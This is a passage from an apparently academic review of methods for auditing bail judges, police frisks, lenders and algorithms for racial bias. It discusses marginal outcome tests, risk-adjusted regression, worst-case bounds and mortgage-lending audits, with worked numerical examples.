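Auditing an algorithm takes more information than auditing judges. Court records show how everyone a judge released behaved, but an algorithm may recommend releasing people whom judges jailed. So besides each group's average risk, the auditor has to estimate the share of its defendants whom the algorithm would release and who would then commit misconduct. Arnold and colleagues estimate both by extrapolating from the most lenient judges.

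In later work, they used these estimates to build a different kind of algorithm. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024), in *Building Non-Discriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, consider scores that add up a defendant's characteristics, each multiplied by a weight. The gap in scores between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential is then

Δ = Σ Γₖ × βₖ, summed over the characteristics k,

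where βₖ is the weight on a characteristic and Γₖ is how much it differs between Black and white defendants with the same potential. Suppose a score adds 2 percentage points of risk for each earlier conviction, and Black defendants have on average half a conviction more than white defendants who would behave the same way, perhaps because of biased policing in the past. Convictions then add 1 point to the gap in scores.

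The solution is to subtract the difference before building the score. In this example, the developer would subtract half a conviction from every Black defendant's total, adjust each of the other characteristics by its own difference, and fit the model to the adjusted data. Estimating these differences again requires knowing how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which the researchers infer from the lenient judges' cases.

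With a conventional algorithm, Black defendants' risk scores were 2.5 points (8%) higher than those of white defendants with the same potential. The adjusted algorithm removed this difference, and its average squared error was 12.1% lower. Its predictions improved, although an extra constraint usually makes them worse, because the conventional algorithm was trained only on released defendants, while the adjusted one corrected for the missing outcomes of those who were not released.

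The legal position is unclear. An unadjusted score may be open to a claim of disparate impact. But the adjustment uses race explicitly, so two defendants of different races with identical records can get different scores, which may be open to a claim of disparate treatment (intentional discrimination). The adjustment also changes only the advice, so the final decisions would still need an audit.

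### Whether the missing document counts as discrimination

The lender's three processes, which each approve 800 of every 1,000 applicants in group A and 700 in group B, show what Δ includes. Suppose now that applicants flagged for the missing document default 50% of the time and unflagged ones 10%. As before, refusals under the double standard are random, and every applicant has a 10% risk of default under unequal misreading. Group A comes first in each pair.

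| | Approval rate, would repay | Approval rate, would default | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing document | 88%, 81% | 44%, 32% | 8.2 points |
| Double standard | 88%, 77% | 44%, 39% | 10 points |
| Unequal misreading | 80%, 70% | 80%, 70% | 10 points |

Unlike an outcome test, this measure fully detects the random refusals. If the two groups have the same average risk, as in the last two rows, Δ equals the whole gap in approval rates.

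But the measure also attributes 8.2 of the 10 points to discrimination when officers only follow the document. This happens because the document's flags are inaccurate: half of the flagged applicants would have repaid, and group B has more flags. If officers behaved in the same way, Δ would be zero if every flagged applicant would default and no unflagged one would, and 10 points if the flag had nothing to do with repayment.

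There is a reasonable argument for counting the 8.2 points. As in the earlier example of two risk bands, more people in group B miss out on loans they would have repaid (150, compared with 100 in group A). Under US disparate impact law, a practice with this effect can be illegal even if it predicts default, provided a less harmful one would serve the lender about as well. For example, if a few more months of bank statements would show which flagged applicants are likely to repay, it would be hard for the lender to justify not asking for them.

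If no better information exists, the case is much weaker, because closing the gap would again require holding the two groups to different standards of risk. To close it without refusing more of group A, the officers would have to approve about 84 of group B's 300 flagged applicants while still rejecting all 200 flagged applicants in group A. The 8.2-point gap is therefore a reason to look for a better document, but it is not evidence that the officers misused the existing one.

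Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, make a related criticism. Arnold and colleagues can estimate Δ without a model of how judges think, but the appropriate remedy depends on the cause. Training might correct mistaken beliefs, for instance, but it wouldn't make a document more informative. An auditor with only the values 8.2 and 10 couldn't tell which lender had prejudiced officers.

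### Comparing marginal defendants

An auditor looking for a double standard of risk would ideally compare only marginal cases, to avoid infra-marginality. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, 2018) does this with a marginal outcome test, which uses randomly assigned judges.

Suppose a strict judge and a lenient judge in the same court receive comparable defendants, and the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, plus some others. The following numbers are invented.

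| Per 100 defendants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Strict judge: released, of whom committed misconduct | 70, 14 | 70, 17 |
| Lenient judge: released, of whom committed misconduct | 80, 20 | 80, 21 |
| Extra people released by the lenient judge | 10 | 10 |
| Extra misconduct | 6 | 4 |
| Misconduct rate among the extra people | 60% | 40% |

The two judges disagree only about the extra ten people in each group. The white defendants among them were riskier, which suggests that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. An ordinary outcome test on the lenient judge's decisions would compare misconduct rates of 25% for white defendants and 26% for Black defendants, and would instead suggest slight leniency towards Black defendants.

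With only two judges, the extra people the lenient judge releases may include some whose risk is not close to either judge's limit. If the strict judge releases anyone with a risk of up to 30% and the lenient judge anyone up to 50%, the extra white defendants might have an average risk of 45% and the extra Black defendants 35%, although neither judge is biased. The problem is smaller when there are many judges whose release rates differ only slightly.

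Arnold, Dobbie and Yang concluded that bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia were biased against Black defendants. The bias was considerably larger among inexperienced and part-time judges. The researchers also found suggestive evidence that the bias came from stereotypes that exaggerate the danger of releasing Black defendants. Experience may not have the same effect everywhere, since Arnold, Dobbie and Hull found less racial bias among newly appointed judges in New York.

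### How an unbiased judge can fail

Canay and colleagues object that marginal outcomes may say little about bias even if the auditor knows them exactly. The difficulty is that judges may care about more than misconduct. In general, a judge's rule is

D = 1 if R ≤ τ(G, U),

where R is the defendant's risk given everything the judge can see, and τ is the highest risk that the judge will accept from that person. The limit may depend on unrecorded considerations, U, such as the harm that jail would do to the defendant's family. Canay and colleagues call a judge unbiased if the limit does not depend on race among people who are alike in other respects.

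Consider an unbiased judge who releases white and Black defendants with a risk of up to 20%, or up to 60% if they look after a young child. Half of the defendants in each group look after a child, and doing so is unrelated to risk. Suppose that three times as many white defendants have a 20% risk as a 60% risk, and that the reverse is true of Black defendants. If the judge raises both limits slightly, the newly released people might be as follows.

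| | At about 20% risk, no child | At about 60% risk, with a child | Expected misconduct | Misconduct rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30 | 10 | 12 of 40 | 30% |
| Black | 10 | 30 | 20 of 40 | 50% |

The marginal outcome test would falsely indicate that the judge is biased against white defendants, because the judge has two limits and the groups have different numbers of people near each one. The data are correct, and clear-cut cases have not distorted the averages. Ordinary omitted-variable bias doesn't explain the result either, because the two groups have the same number of parents.

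The same mechanism can hide a double standard. Suppose another judge applies those limits to white defendants but accepts a risk of only 15% from Black defendants without a child and 35% from those with one. If three times as many Black defendants are at the 35% limit as at the 15% limit, marginal misconduct is 30% in both groups. The judge passes the test despite being harsher towards Black defendants both with and without a child. Canay and colleagues prove that, without further restrictions, a biased judge and an unbiased one can each produce a positive, negative or zero difference in marginal outcomes.

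A judge can have several risk limits even without an extra aim. Canay and colleagues cite evidence that bail judges overestimate the risk of defendants who face a serious charge but have short criminal records. A judge who makes this mistake in effect accepts less risk from these defendants than from others, even while trying to treat everyone alike. The auditor's measure can also make the limits differ, for example if it counts all misconduct equally but the judge worries more about violence.

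### The restriction that restores the test

The test works again if the limit depends only on the judge and the defendant's race, so that the rule becomes

D = 1 if R ≤ τ(G).

Marginal defendants of the same race then all have the same risk, which is the judge's limit for that race, so the difference in marginal misconduct between white and Black defendants equals the difference in limits. Economists call this an extended Roy model, after an early model of how workers choose occupations.

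The limit can also vary with recorded features, as long as the auditor compares people who share them. In the example of the unbiased judge, an auditor who knew which defendants had children would find marginal misconduct of 60% among parents in both groups and 20% among everyone else. The test would then no longer show bias.

The restriction is demanding for bail judges. It rules out any concern about a defendant's job or family that isn't in the record, and any prejudice about unrecorded traits such as speech or body weight. It also requires that judges' mistakes in predicting misconduct be unrelated to such traits. Canay and colleagues think the restriction may be more reasonable for loan officers who have detailed data on past borrowers and a well-measured financial goal. In disability insurance, an auditor might compare how much rejected applicants later work. The restriction would then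 require examiners to consider only ability to work.

An auditor can test an implication of the restriction. If judges release people strictly in order of risk, more lenient judges must have riskier marginal defendants. Marginal misconduct that stays level or falls as release rates rise would contradict the model, but a rise wouldn't prove it right, because judges with other aims could produce the same pattern.

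### What a failed test still rules out

Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020) responded by defining bias more precisely in a correction to their article. They call a judge racially biased if accurate statistical discrimination alone cannot explain the judge's decisions. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, works out what the test can detect under this definition.

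A judge who practises accurate statistical discrimination predicts misconduct correctly from some set of information, which may include race, and releases everyone whose predicted risk is below a single limit. Marginal defendants of both races then have a risk equal to that limit. So if misconduct rates among marginal defendants differ by race, the judge cannot have decided this way. Hull's argument requires only that the judge could in principle rank defendants by how suitable they are for release. The auditor doesn't need to know what information the judge used.

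Hull also looks at how marginal misconduct changes as the judge releases more people. If marginal misconduct rises steadily in both groups and the two limits differ, the decisions look like those of a judge who predicts accurately but prefers one group. If it doesn't rise, the judge must be mispredicting misconduct or pursuing another aim, whether or not the marginal outcomes are equal. Hull stresses that these descriptions of how the decisions look don't establish what the judge intended.

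Hull's strongest example is a judge who never asks about drug use. Among the defendants this judge rates at 30% risk, the judge would have rated some at 10% and others at 50% after asking. The judge releases everyone rated at 30% or below, regardless of race. Under Canay and colleagues' approach, if the available information includes drug use, the judge's limit varies with it, so the test is unreliable. But the marginal misconduct rate is 30% in both racial groups, so the judge passes. Hull argues that this is the right result, because the judge has accurate beliefs and treats both groups alike.

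The judge who spares parents is a harder case for Hull's definition. That judge fails the test because the aim of sparing parents also influences the decisions. Hull would therefore classify the decisions as racially biased, even though changing a defendant's race would not change the highest risk the judge accepts. The result is useful to an organisation that wants decisions based only on misconduct, because it shows that the judge is not following that instruction. But if the law allows judges to consider children, the label "racially biased" is misleading. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of Hull's paper likewise notes that a failed test doesn't establish prejudice and may reflect systematic mistakes.

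Hull therefore disagrees with Canay and colleagues mainly about what to call bias. On either view, an auditor who finds unequal marginal outcomes has to find out what else the judge was trying to achieve before concluding that the judge dislikes one group.

A decision-maker can also pass the marginal outcome test while treating groups very differently. Hull describes Feigenberg and Miller's study of Texas traffic stops, in which troopers searched minority drivers more often but marginal searches were equally productive across groups. Among drivers who looked alike in the records, the troopers seem to have chosen whom to search more or less at random. As with the lender's random refusals, Δ detects this difference in treatment and a marginal outcome test does not. A judge can also fail the test while treating the groups equally, since releasing people with the same potential at the same rate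 may require different limits for each group.

### Judges who differ in skill

So far, the strict and lenient judges have differed only in how much risk they accept. Real judges also differ in how well they can tell who will misbehave. A more skilled judge can release the same number of people as a colleague and see less misconduct. This makes it harder to estimate average risk and to find marginal cases.

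The line used to estimate average risk may reflect judges' skill as well as their leniency. Suppose the true average risk is 40%. Judges who release 70% of defendants see misconduct in 32.5% of the people they release, and equally skilled judges who release 90% see 37.5%. A straight line through these points correctly reaches 40% at a release rate of 100%. If the more lenient judges are also more skilled, they might see misconduct in only 36% of the people they release. The line would then reach 37.75%, which is too low.

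Skill doesn't matter for a judge who releases everyone, because that judge doesn't choose between defendants. Very lenient judges are therefore especially useful, which is a good reason to give them more weight. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull show that, in a simple version of the problem, differences in skill need not cause an error. A straight line gives the right answer if average skill is the same at every level of leniency, and a quadratic curve does if average skill rises or falls steadily with leniency. Errors distort Δ most when they differ by race, for instance if lenient judges are better than strict ones at assessing white defendants but no better at assessing Black defendants.

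Marginal outcome tests are more vulnerable. In the example with the strict and lenient judges, the auditor could attribute the 6 extra cases of misconduct to the 10 extra white defendants only because the lenient judge released everyone the strict judge would have. Economists call this condition monotonicity. If the lenient judge were also better at spotting risk, they might jail some people whom the strict judge would release, and release safer people instead. The lenient judge's 80 white defendants might then produce 14 cases of misconduct, the same as the strict judge's 70, and the calculation would give a marginal misconduct rate of zero. With 12 cases, it would give −20%, which is impossible.

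New York's judges violate monotonicity. Among judges with similar release rates, the misconduct rates of released defendants varied more than chance would explain, and formal tests rejected monotonicity for both white and Black defendants. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull therefore let skill vary between judges in their model. When they instead assumed that all judges were equally skilled at assessing defendants of a given race, they still found that marginal white defendants were riskier than marginal Black defendants. This somewhat reassured them about the earlier results from Miami and Philadelphia, which relied on monotonicity.

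Monotonicity is also irrelevant to the objection by Canay and colleagues, which concerns a single judge. Suppose every judge in a court accepts 40 percentage points more risk from parents, and the judges differ only in overall leniency. The lenient judges then release everyone the strict ones would, so the auditor can measure marginal misconduct correctly. But marginal misconduct can still differ between white and Black defendants even if no judge takes race into account.

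## Adjusting for the record and bounding what is missing

Many organisations don't assign cases at random, and some don't record which employee decided each one. Their auditors have only the files, the decisions and the outcomes of approved cases. A simple comparison of decision rates can suffer from omitted-variable bias, and adjusting for everything in the file can introduce included-variable bias. Risk-adjusted regression, which Jung and colleagues developed for the New York police stops, addresses included-variable bias by adjusting only for each person's estimated risk. It then checks how serious omitted-variable bias could be.

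### Comparing decisions at equal estimated risk

For the police stops, the method works as follows.

1. Take the people whom officers frisked, and train a model to predict from everything on the stop form whether a frisk finds a weapon.
2. Use the model to estimate the risk for everyone, including people whom officers did not frisk.
3. Compare how often officers frisked people of different races who had the same estimated risk.
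4. Calculate how much unrecorded information could change the result.

The third step uses the equation

log-odds of a frisk = θ(group) + g(estimated risk),

where g is a flexible curve and θ is the difference between groups that remains at equal risk. The model in the first step can use race and gender. This may seem odd in an audit for bias, but leaving them out can distort the estimates. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, for example, so a model that ignores gender overstates women's risk.

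In risk-adjusted regression, a feature matters only as far as it predicts the outcome, whereas an ordinary regression gives each feature whatever weight best explains the officers' decisions, even if the feature has nothing to do with weapons. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, in *Supporting Information for Measuring Disparate Impact in Human and Machine Decisions*, illustrate the difference with a simplified version of the *Griggs* case. Suppose a company promotes only employees with a high school diploma, and their chance of promotion rises steadily from 0 to 100% with experience. If 70% of white employees and 30% of Black employees have diplomas, and experience is the same in both groups, the company promotes 35% of white employees and 15% of Black employees. A regression that adjusts for both diplomas and experience shows no racial gap, while one that adjusts only for experience shows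 the full 20-point gap.

Auditors rarely have a ruling like *Griggs* on which features are irrelevant, and most features predict the outcome at least slightly. If auditors estimate risk first, they can use the outcome data to determine how much each feature should count.

### Frisks in New York

Jung and colleagues trained their model on stops from 2008 and 2009 and applied it to about 1.2 million stops from 2010 and 2011. Over the whole period, officers frisked 44% of the white pedestrians they stopped, 57% of the Black pedestrians and 58% of the Hispanic pedestrians. The table shows the odds of a frisk relative to the odds for white pedestrians, where 1 means no difference.

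| Adjustment | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Everything known before the frisk | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Estimated risk | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Estimated risk, police precinct and type of location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Adjusting for risk makes the gap larger, because the white pedestrians officers stopped were more likely to be armed. Their average estimated risk was 2.7%, compared with 1.5% for Black and 1.7% for Hispanic pedestrians. Officers also responded only weakly to risk, frisking more than 40% of even the people with the lowest estimated risk.

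The gap doesn't show that officers reacted to race. Jung and colleagues simulated stops in which the chance of a frisk depended on the other items on the form but not on race. The true odds ratios at equal risk were still 1.6 for Black pedestrians and 1.7 for Hispanic pedestrians, because the simulated officers gave weight to items that were more common in stops of minority pedestrians but were weak predictors of weapons. Risk-adjusted regression recovered these ratios almost exactly. Ordinary regression measures a different kind of bias, unequal treatment of similar records, and correctly found none.

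A single odds ratio can also hide differences between levels of risk. Officers frisked low-risk Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally low-risk Black pedestrians, but at high risk they frisked Black pedestrians more often. Which of these two groups fared worse therefore depends on how the auditor weights the levels. Officers frisked both groups more often than white pedestrians at every level of risk, so the choice of weights doesn't change the direction of that comparison.

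Grossman, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Reconciling Legal and Empirical Conceptions of Disparate Impact*, found a similar pattern in about 1.5 million California police stops from 2022. Officers searched Black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with a comparable estimated risk of carrying contraband. Grossman and colleagues prefer this comparison to the measure Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used for bail judges, which compares people with the same eventual outcome. They object that a judge who uses the evidence as well as possible can still show a gap on that measure if the groups differ in risk, as in the earlier example of the lender with a safer and a riskier band.

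Risk adjustment avoids that objection but needs more data. The bail measure requires only each group's average risk, while risk-adjusted regression requires a good risk estimate for every individual. Gaebler and Goel consider the method effective when such data exist, but say its data requirements limit where auditors can use it.

### How much could unrecorded information matter?

The model learns only from people whom officers frisked. Suppose officers tend to frisk people who answer questions suspiciously, and the form doesn't record the answers. Frisked people are then more likely to be armed than unfrisked people whose forms record the same details, so the model overestimates the unfrisked people's risk.

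To see how much this could matter, Jung and colleagues imagine a hidden trait, such as giving suspicious answers. The auditor chooses how common the trait is in each racial group, how much it raises the odds of a frisk, and how much it raises the odds of having a weapon. These choices and the recorded frisks and weapons determine what the gap at equal risk would be. The auditor repeats the calculation for many combinations and reports the smallest and largest gaps.

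Jung and colleagues allowed an unrecorded trait to have any frequency in each racial group and to multiply both the odds of being frisked and the odds of having a weapon by as much as three. Across that range, officers still frisked Black and Hispanic pedestrians more often than equally risky white ones.

The limit of three was chosen by testing it on simulated stops where the true gaps were known. When 20 items describing the circumstances of each stop, such as "fits description", were deleted, the resulting range still easily contained the truth. Even the uncorrected estimates changed little, because a hidden trait has to be fairly common and related to race, frisks and weapons to have much effect. This is a sensible way to choose a limit, but it assumes that what officers leave off the form matters no more than those 20 items.

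The later version of the analysis replaces these choices with one number, ε, the average difference between people's true and estimated risks. A computer searches for the smallest and largest gaps compatible with that amount of error, while keeping the average risk of frisked people consistent with the data. An auditor can then report how large ε must be for the gap to disappear. In the police stops, an ε of 1 percentage point would be a large error, since average estimated risk was below 3% in every group.

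Risk adjustment doesn't help in the earlier example of the lender with 2,000 identical files. Borrowers in both groups default 10% of the time, so the model gives every applicant a risk of 10%, and the 10-point gap in approvals remains. That gap is misleading if the officers were following a missing document that predicts default. A sensitivity analysis with a limit of three would also miss this possibility, because it assumes that a missing factor can at most triple the odds of rejection, and officers reject every applicant the document flags.

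The recorded outcome can also be a poor substitute for what the decision-maker cares about. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023) give the examples of using arrests to measure reoffending and the cost of care to measure medical need. As in the bail study, biased arrests would hide some of the disparity, because the model would overstate Black people's risk. Frisks are an unusually good case for risk adjustment because their purpose is clear and officers record whether they find a weapon.

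### Worst-case bounds

An auditor who doesn't trust a risk model can use the records alone to calculate a range for the true risk. Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants with the same record. They release 700, of whom 140 offend, and detain 300. As in the earlier example of 100 loan applicants, the true risk is between 14%, if none of the detained defendants would have offended, and 44%, if all of them would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* connects this reasoning to work by the economist Charles Manski in 1989.

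The same counts limit how many harmless people the judges detained. They released 560 people who did not offend. If all 300 detained people were harmless too, the judges detained 300 of 860 harmless people, or 35%. If none of the 300 were harmless, the share is 0%. In general, if judges release a share s of defendants and a share m of those released offend, then

s × m ≤ risk ≤ s × m + (1 − s),

0 ≤ share of harmless people detained ≤ (1 − s)/(1 − s × m).

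To narrow these ranges, the auditor has to assume something about the detained people's risk. The people whom judges released have a risk of 20% here. Let k be the detained people's risk divided by that 20%.

| k | Detained people who would offend | Risk among all 1,000 | Harmless people whom judges detained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 35% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 23% | 27% |
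| 2 | 40% | 26% | 24% |
| 3 | 60% | 32% | 18% |
| 5 | 100% | 44% | 0% |

If detained people are 1 to 1.5 times as risky as released ones, the true risk is between 20% and 23%, and judges detained between 27% and 30% of harmless people. The court records are identical in every row of the table, so the narrowness of these ranges comes entirely from the assumption about relative risk, and the auditor has to defend both limits of that assumption.

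The lower limit depends on the assumption that the people judges detain are, on average, no safer than the people they release. This is reasonable if judges have useful information or decide at random. It would be wrong if they detained people because of something like an accent that happened to be more common among safer defendants.

The upper limit on k is an assumption about how much judges can learn from information outside the record. The earlier estimates for New York City suggest that 1.5 can be too low. Among white defendants, about 27% of those released committed misconduct, while the extrapolation from lenient judges implies that about 61% of those detained would have done so. That makes k about 2.3, compared with about 2.0 for Black defendants. An auditor who had assumed a k of 1 to 1.5 would have put white defendants' average risk between 27% and 30%, a narrow range that excludes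 the preferred estimate of 34.6%. Some of the difference between released and detained people comes from recorded features, however, so k should be lower among people with the same record.

The assumption matters even more when comparing groups. Suppose the 1,000 defendants above belong to group A, and judges also see 1,000 people from group B with the same record. They release 600 people from group B, and 120 of those offend. In the worst-case ranges, judges detain 0% to 35% of harmless people in group A and 0% to 45% in group B, so either group could have fared worse. If k is between 1 and 1.5 in both groups, the ranges narrow to 27% to 30% in group A and 37% to 40% in group B, so harmless people in group B fare worse. But if k is 1 in group A and about 2.4 in group B, judges detain 30% of harmless people in both. The auditor can conclude that judges treated harmless people in group B worse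 only after ruling out that judges had much better unrecorded information about that group.

### Detecting prediction mistakes despite private information

Bounds can also show that a judge must be making mistakes, even if the judge knows things the auditor doesn't. The economist Ashesh Rambachan developed such a test in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024).

Suppose a judge predicts misconduct accurately from the record and any private information, and releases everyone whose risk is no higher than a single limit, τ. Nobody the judge releases then has a risk above τ, and nobody the judge detains has a risk below it. So for any two kinds of record, x and x′,

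misconduct rate among people released with record x ≤ τ ≤ misconduct rate that people detained with record x′ would have had.

Private information cannot explain a violation of this rule, because an accurate judge would have used that information to put each person on the correct side of the limit.

Nobody observes the rate on the right. If it could be as high as 100%, no judge would fail the test, so the auditor needs a tighter upper bound. That bound can come from an assumption about k or, as in Rambachan's study of New York City bail decisions, from the random assignment of cases to judges.

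For example, suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants with long criminal records, and 280 of them (40%) offend. The judge also releases 700 of 1,000 defendants with short records, and 60 of them offend. A more lenient colleague releases 950 of a comparable 1,000 defendants with short records, and 95 of them offend. Even if the 50 people the colleague detained would all have offended, at most 145 of the 1,000 would offend if everyone were released. The first judge released 60 of these offenders, so at most 85 of the 300 people that judge detained, or about 28%, would have offended. The judge therefore released people with an average risk of 40% while detaining people with an average risk of at most about 28%, which a judge who assessed risk accurately and applied a single risk limit to everyone could not have done.

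Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the New York judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct from defendants' characteristics. The true share may be higher, because the bounds can be too wide to reveal a judge's mistakes. Rambachan also estimates that letting an algorithm decide the kinds of case where these mistakes occur would improve on the judges' decisions.

The test depends on an assumption about which features may affect the limit. If the judge accepts more risk from people with long records for some reason other than misconduct, the example doesn't prove a mistake. For instance, the auditor can let the limit differ by race and compare only defendants of the same race. A violation then suggests that the judge misreads criminal records, but it doesn't show racial bias. If the auditor instead compares defendants whose records differ only in race, a violation could come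 from a double standard or from mistaken beliefs about one group.

### Looking for a fairer algorithm

An auditor may also want to know whether a different algorithm would be fairer, since a less discriminatory alternative can decide a disparate impact case. Grossman and colleagues found such alternatives for the California searches. Searching only people above a certain estimated risk would have found more contraband with fewer searches and smaller racial disparities. But this conclusion relies on risk estimates for people who weren't searched.

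*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* examines when an auditor can reach such a conclusion without knowing the missing outcomes. An algorithm is on the "fairness-accuracy frontier" if no alternative improves one group's accuracy, the other group's accuracy or fairness without worsening at least one of the other two. When judges may have private information, the paper's results apply if the auditor measures accuracy by the share of people the algorithm classifies wrongly, and unfairness by the gap between the groups' decision rates. The gap doesn't depend on outcomes, so the missing outcomes make only accuracy uncertain.

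An auditor can find an improvement without knowing the exact risk, as with the 1,000 defendants whose risk is between 14% and 44%. An algorithm that recommends detaining all of them is wrong about at least 56%, since at least that many are harmless. One that recommends releasing all of them is wrong about at most 44%. Suppose this record is equally common in two groups, with the same range of risk in each. Switching the recommendation from detention to release would then make the algorithm more accurate for both groups and leave the gap between their release rates unchanged, whatever the 300 detained people would have done. If the range had included 50%, the auditor could not have been sure that the switch would improve accuracy.

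More generally, the paper proves that if no possible set of missing outcomes would put the current algorithm on the frontier, the auditor can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. The proof has to compare the two algorithms under the same missing outcomes. Comparing their separate ranges of error could hide an improvement, because the ranges may overlap even when one algorithm is always better. The Dane County analysis used a similar idea when it subtracted one unknown error rate from another.

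If release is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same record, and people with every kind of record have some chance of release, the data identify the frontier itself, for any measure of accuracy or fairness. The auditor can then give more weight to released people whose records made release less likely. In the example, judges released 70% of defendants, so each released person counts as 1/0.7, or about 1.43 people. The 140 offenders count as 200, which gives a risk of 20%. This is the same as assuming that k is 1.

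The October 2026 draft is theoretical, with applications to real data still to come. It also assumes that the decision depends only on the algorithm's output. In a court where judges override the advice, a better algorithm might not lead to better decisions.

### Using a few verified decisions

Sometimes an organisation can pay experts to work out the correct decision in a few cases. Dong, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2024), in *Using Machine Bias to Measure Human Bias*, show how to use these cases to estimate a decision-maker's bias, even if that person never saw any of them. They define bias as a difference between groups in how often the decision-maker makes a given type of error, such as rejecting good candidates.

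The method relies on the fact that machine-learning models tend to copy the biases in their training data. To audit a recruiter, for example, the auditor trains a model to imitate the recruiter's past decisions. The auditor then applies the model to candidates whom a panel of senior recruiters has assessed without time pressure. If the model rejects more good women than good men, this suggests that the recruiter does too.

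However, the model may imitate the recruiter less accurately for one group. Suppose the recruiter rejects 10% of qualified men and 20% of qualified women. If the model differs from the recruiter at random in 5% of decisions about men and 15% of decisions about women, it will reject 14% of the qualified men and 29% of the qualified women. The gap will appear to be 15 points, although the true gap is 10. Dong and colleagues therefore adjust the model so that its errors are balanced across groups. If it differed from the recruiter in 5% of decisions about both men and women, it would reject 14% and 23%, and the gap of 9 points would be close to the true one.

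Dong and colleagues tested the method with several types of human bias and data from a range of fields. They compared it with training a model on only the few verified cases, and with Confident Learning, a widely used method for finding mislabelled data. Confident Learning assumes that errors are random among cases with the same correct answer, which isn't true if people make more mistakes about one group. The method did as well as the alternatives or better. Dong and colleagues also proved theoretical guarantees for it and compared it with a variant that lacks them.

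The estimate can be no better than the experts' judgements. Dong and colleagues warn against treating the majority view of the people being audited as correct, because they may all share a bias. They recommend a panel with more time or expertise, although its members could share a bias too. The estimate will also be imprecise if the panel reviews few cases. With 100 good candidates of each sex, the 9-point gap in the example would have a standard error of more than 5 points.

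Another problem arises when people with the same record get different decisions, because the model can imitate only how the recruiter responds to what is in the files. If the recruiter rejects people for their accents, the model will reproduce this only to the extent that the files indicate who has an accent. In the example of the lender with identical files, officers approve most applicants in both groups, so a model that predicts the most likely decision would approve everyone. It would show no wrongful rejections in either group, even if the officers had rejected 100 people in group B because of a double standard.

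## Audits of systems in use

Organisations that use an algorithm to advise human decision-makers can keep better records than auditors usually receive. If they store each recommendation with the final decision, an auditor can do a stage-by-stage audit, following the same people through the process and measuring the gap between groups after each step. How much the auditor can learn depends on what else the organisation recorded, as the following cases from mortgage lending, child welfare, student grants and hiring show.

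### Mortgages with and without credit scores

US lenders have to report most mortgage applications to the government. In 2021 the news organisation The Markup analysed the public version of these reports for 2019, holding 17 factors constant, according to its *Investigations and Tools*. Inman's *Deep dive into mortgage data claims glaring racial disparities* (2021) reported The Markup's finding that lenders were 80% more likely to refuse Black applicants than white applicants with similar debts, incomes and loan sizes. The figure was 50% for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants and 40% for Latino applicants. In Chicago it was 150% for Black applicants, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Racial Disparities in Federal Mortgage Data* (2021). According to National Mortgage News' *Report finds racial bias in mortgage AI decisioning, MBA fires back*, the Mortgage Bankers Association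 replied that the analysis ignored credit scores and credit history, which is the usual objection of omitted-variable bias.

Economists at the Federal Reserve could test the objection because they had access to the confidential version of the data. In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) studied about 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Their data included credit scores and the recommendation of an automated underwriting system, software that checks an application against the standards of a government-backed loan programme. The software may not use race or neighbourhood. An underwriter at the lender makes the final decision and can override the software's recommendation.

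The table shows how much more often lenders refused each group than white applicants, in percentage points.

| Adjusted for | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.1 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Automated recommendation | 4.3 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommendation, credit score, debts, loan size, income, lender and other recorded features | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Adjusting for credit scores considerably reduces the gap for Black applicants. In a slightly larger sample, which includes applications without an automated recommendation, the gap is 11.6 percentage points before any adjustment. Adjusting for the fields that lenders reported before 2018 reduces it to 8.4 points, and also adjusting for credit scores reduces it to 5.0. For the loans most similar to those in The Markup's analysis, the fully adjusted gap is 1.5 points. That is about 30% of the average refusal rate for such loans, far below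 The Markup's 80%.

The remaining gap of two percentage points is small, but it corresponds to about 13,500 refusals among the 676,000 applications from Black applicants in the study.

### What lenders added to the recommendation

The published refusal and disagreement rates also show roughly how often lenders overrode the software in each direction. Because these rates are rounded, the override counts below could be off by almost one.

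| Per 100 applicants | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended for approval | 95 | 86 |
| Recommended, but the lender refused | 5.5 | 9.5 |
| Not recommended, but the lender approved | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Approved by the lender | 92 | 82 |

The racial gap is 9 points in the software's recommendations and about 10 points in the final decisions. Among applicants with the same recommendation and similar files, lenders refused Black applicants more often, by 1.8 points when the software had recommended approval and by 3.0 points when it had not. The overrides nearly cancel out in the overall gap because more Black applicants lacked a recommendation for approval, which gave lenders more chances to override in their favour. An auditor who compared only the two gaps would therefore conclude that human discretion made almost no difference.

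Underwriters may have had good reasons for their decisions that the data omit, such as an applicant's savings. Bhutta and colleagues checked for this using the software's recommendations. The software isn't given applicants' race, so if its recommendations differ between Black and white applicants with similar recorded features, the difference must come from information missing from the researchers' data. They found a difference of 1.5 points for Black applicants. For Hispanic and Asian applicants it was close to zero, so they found no sign of hidden risk that would explain those groups' gaps.

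Bhutta and colleagues then compared the 100 largest lenders. They called a lender strict if it refused white applicants more often than other lenders refused similar white applicants. The unexplained gap for Black applicants was 3.8 percentage points among the strictest third of lenders and 0.7 among the least strict third. The researchers take this as evidence that strict lenders have tougher standards for things like savings, which more minority applicants fail to meet. Borrowers from stricter lenders also fell behind on payments less often, even after the researchers adjusted for recorded risk.

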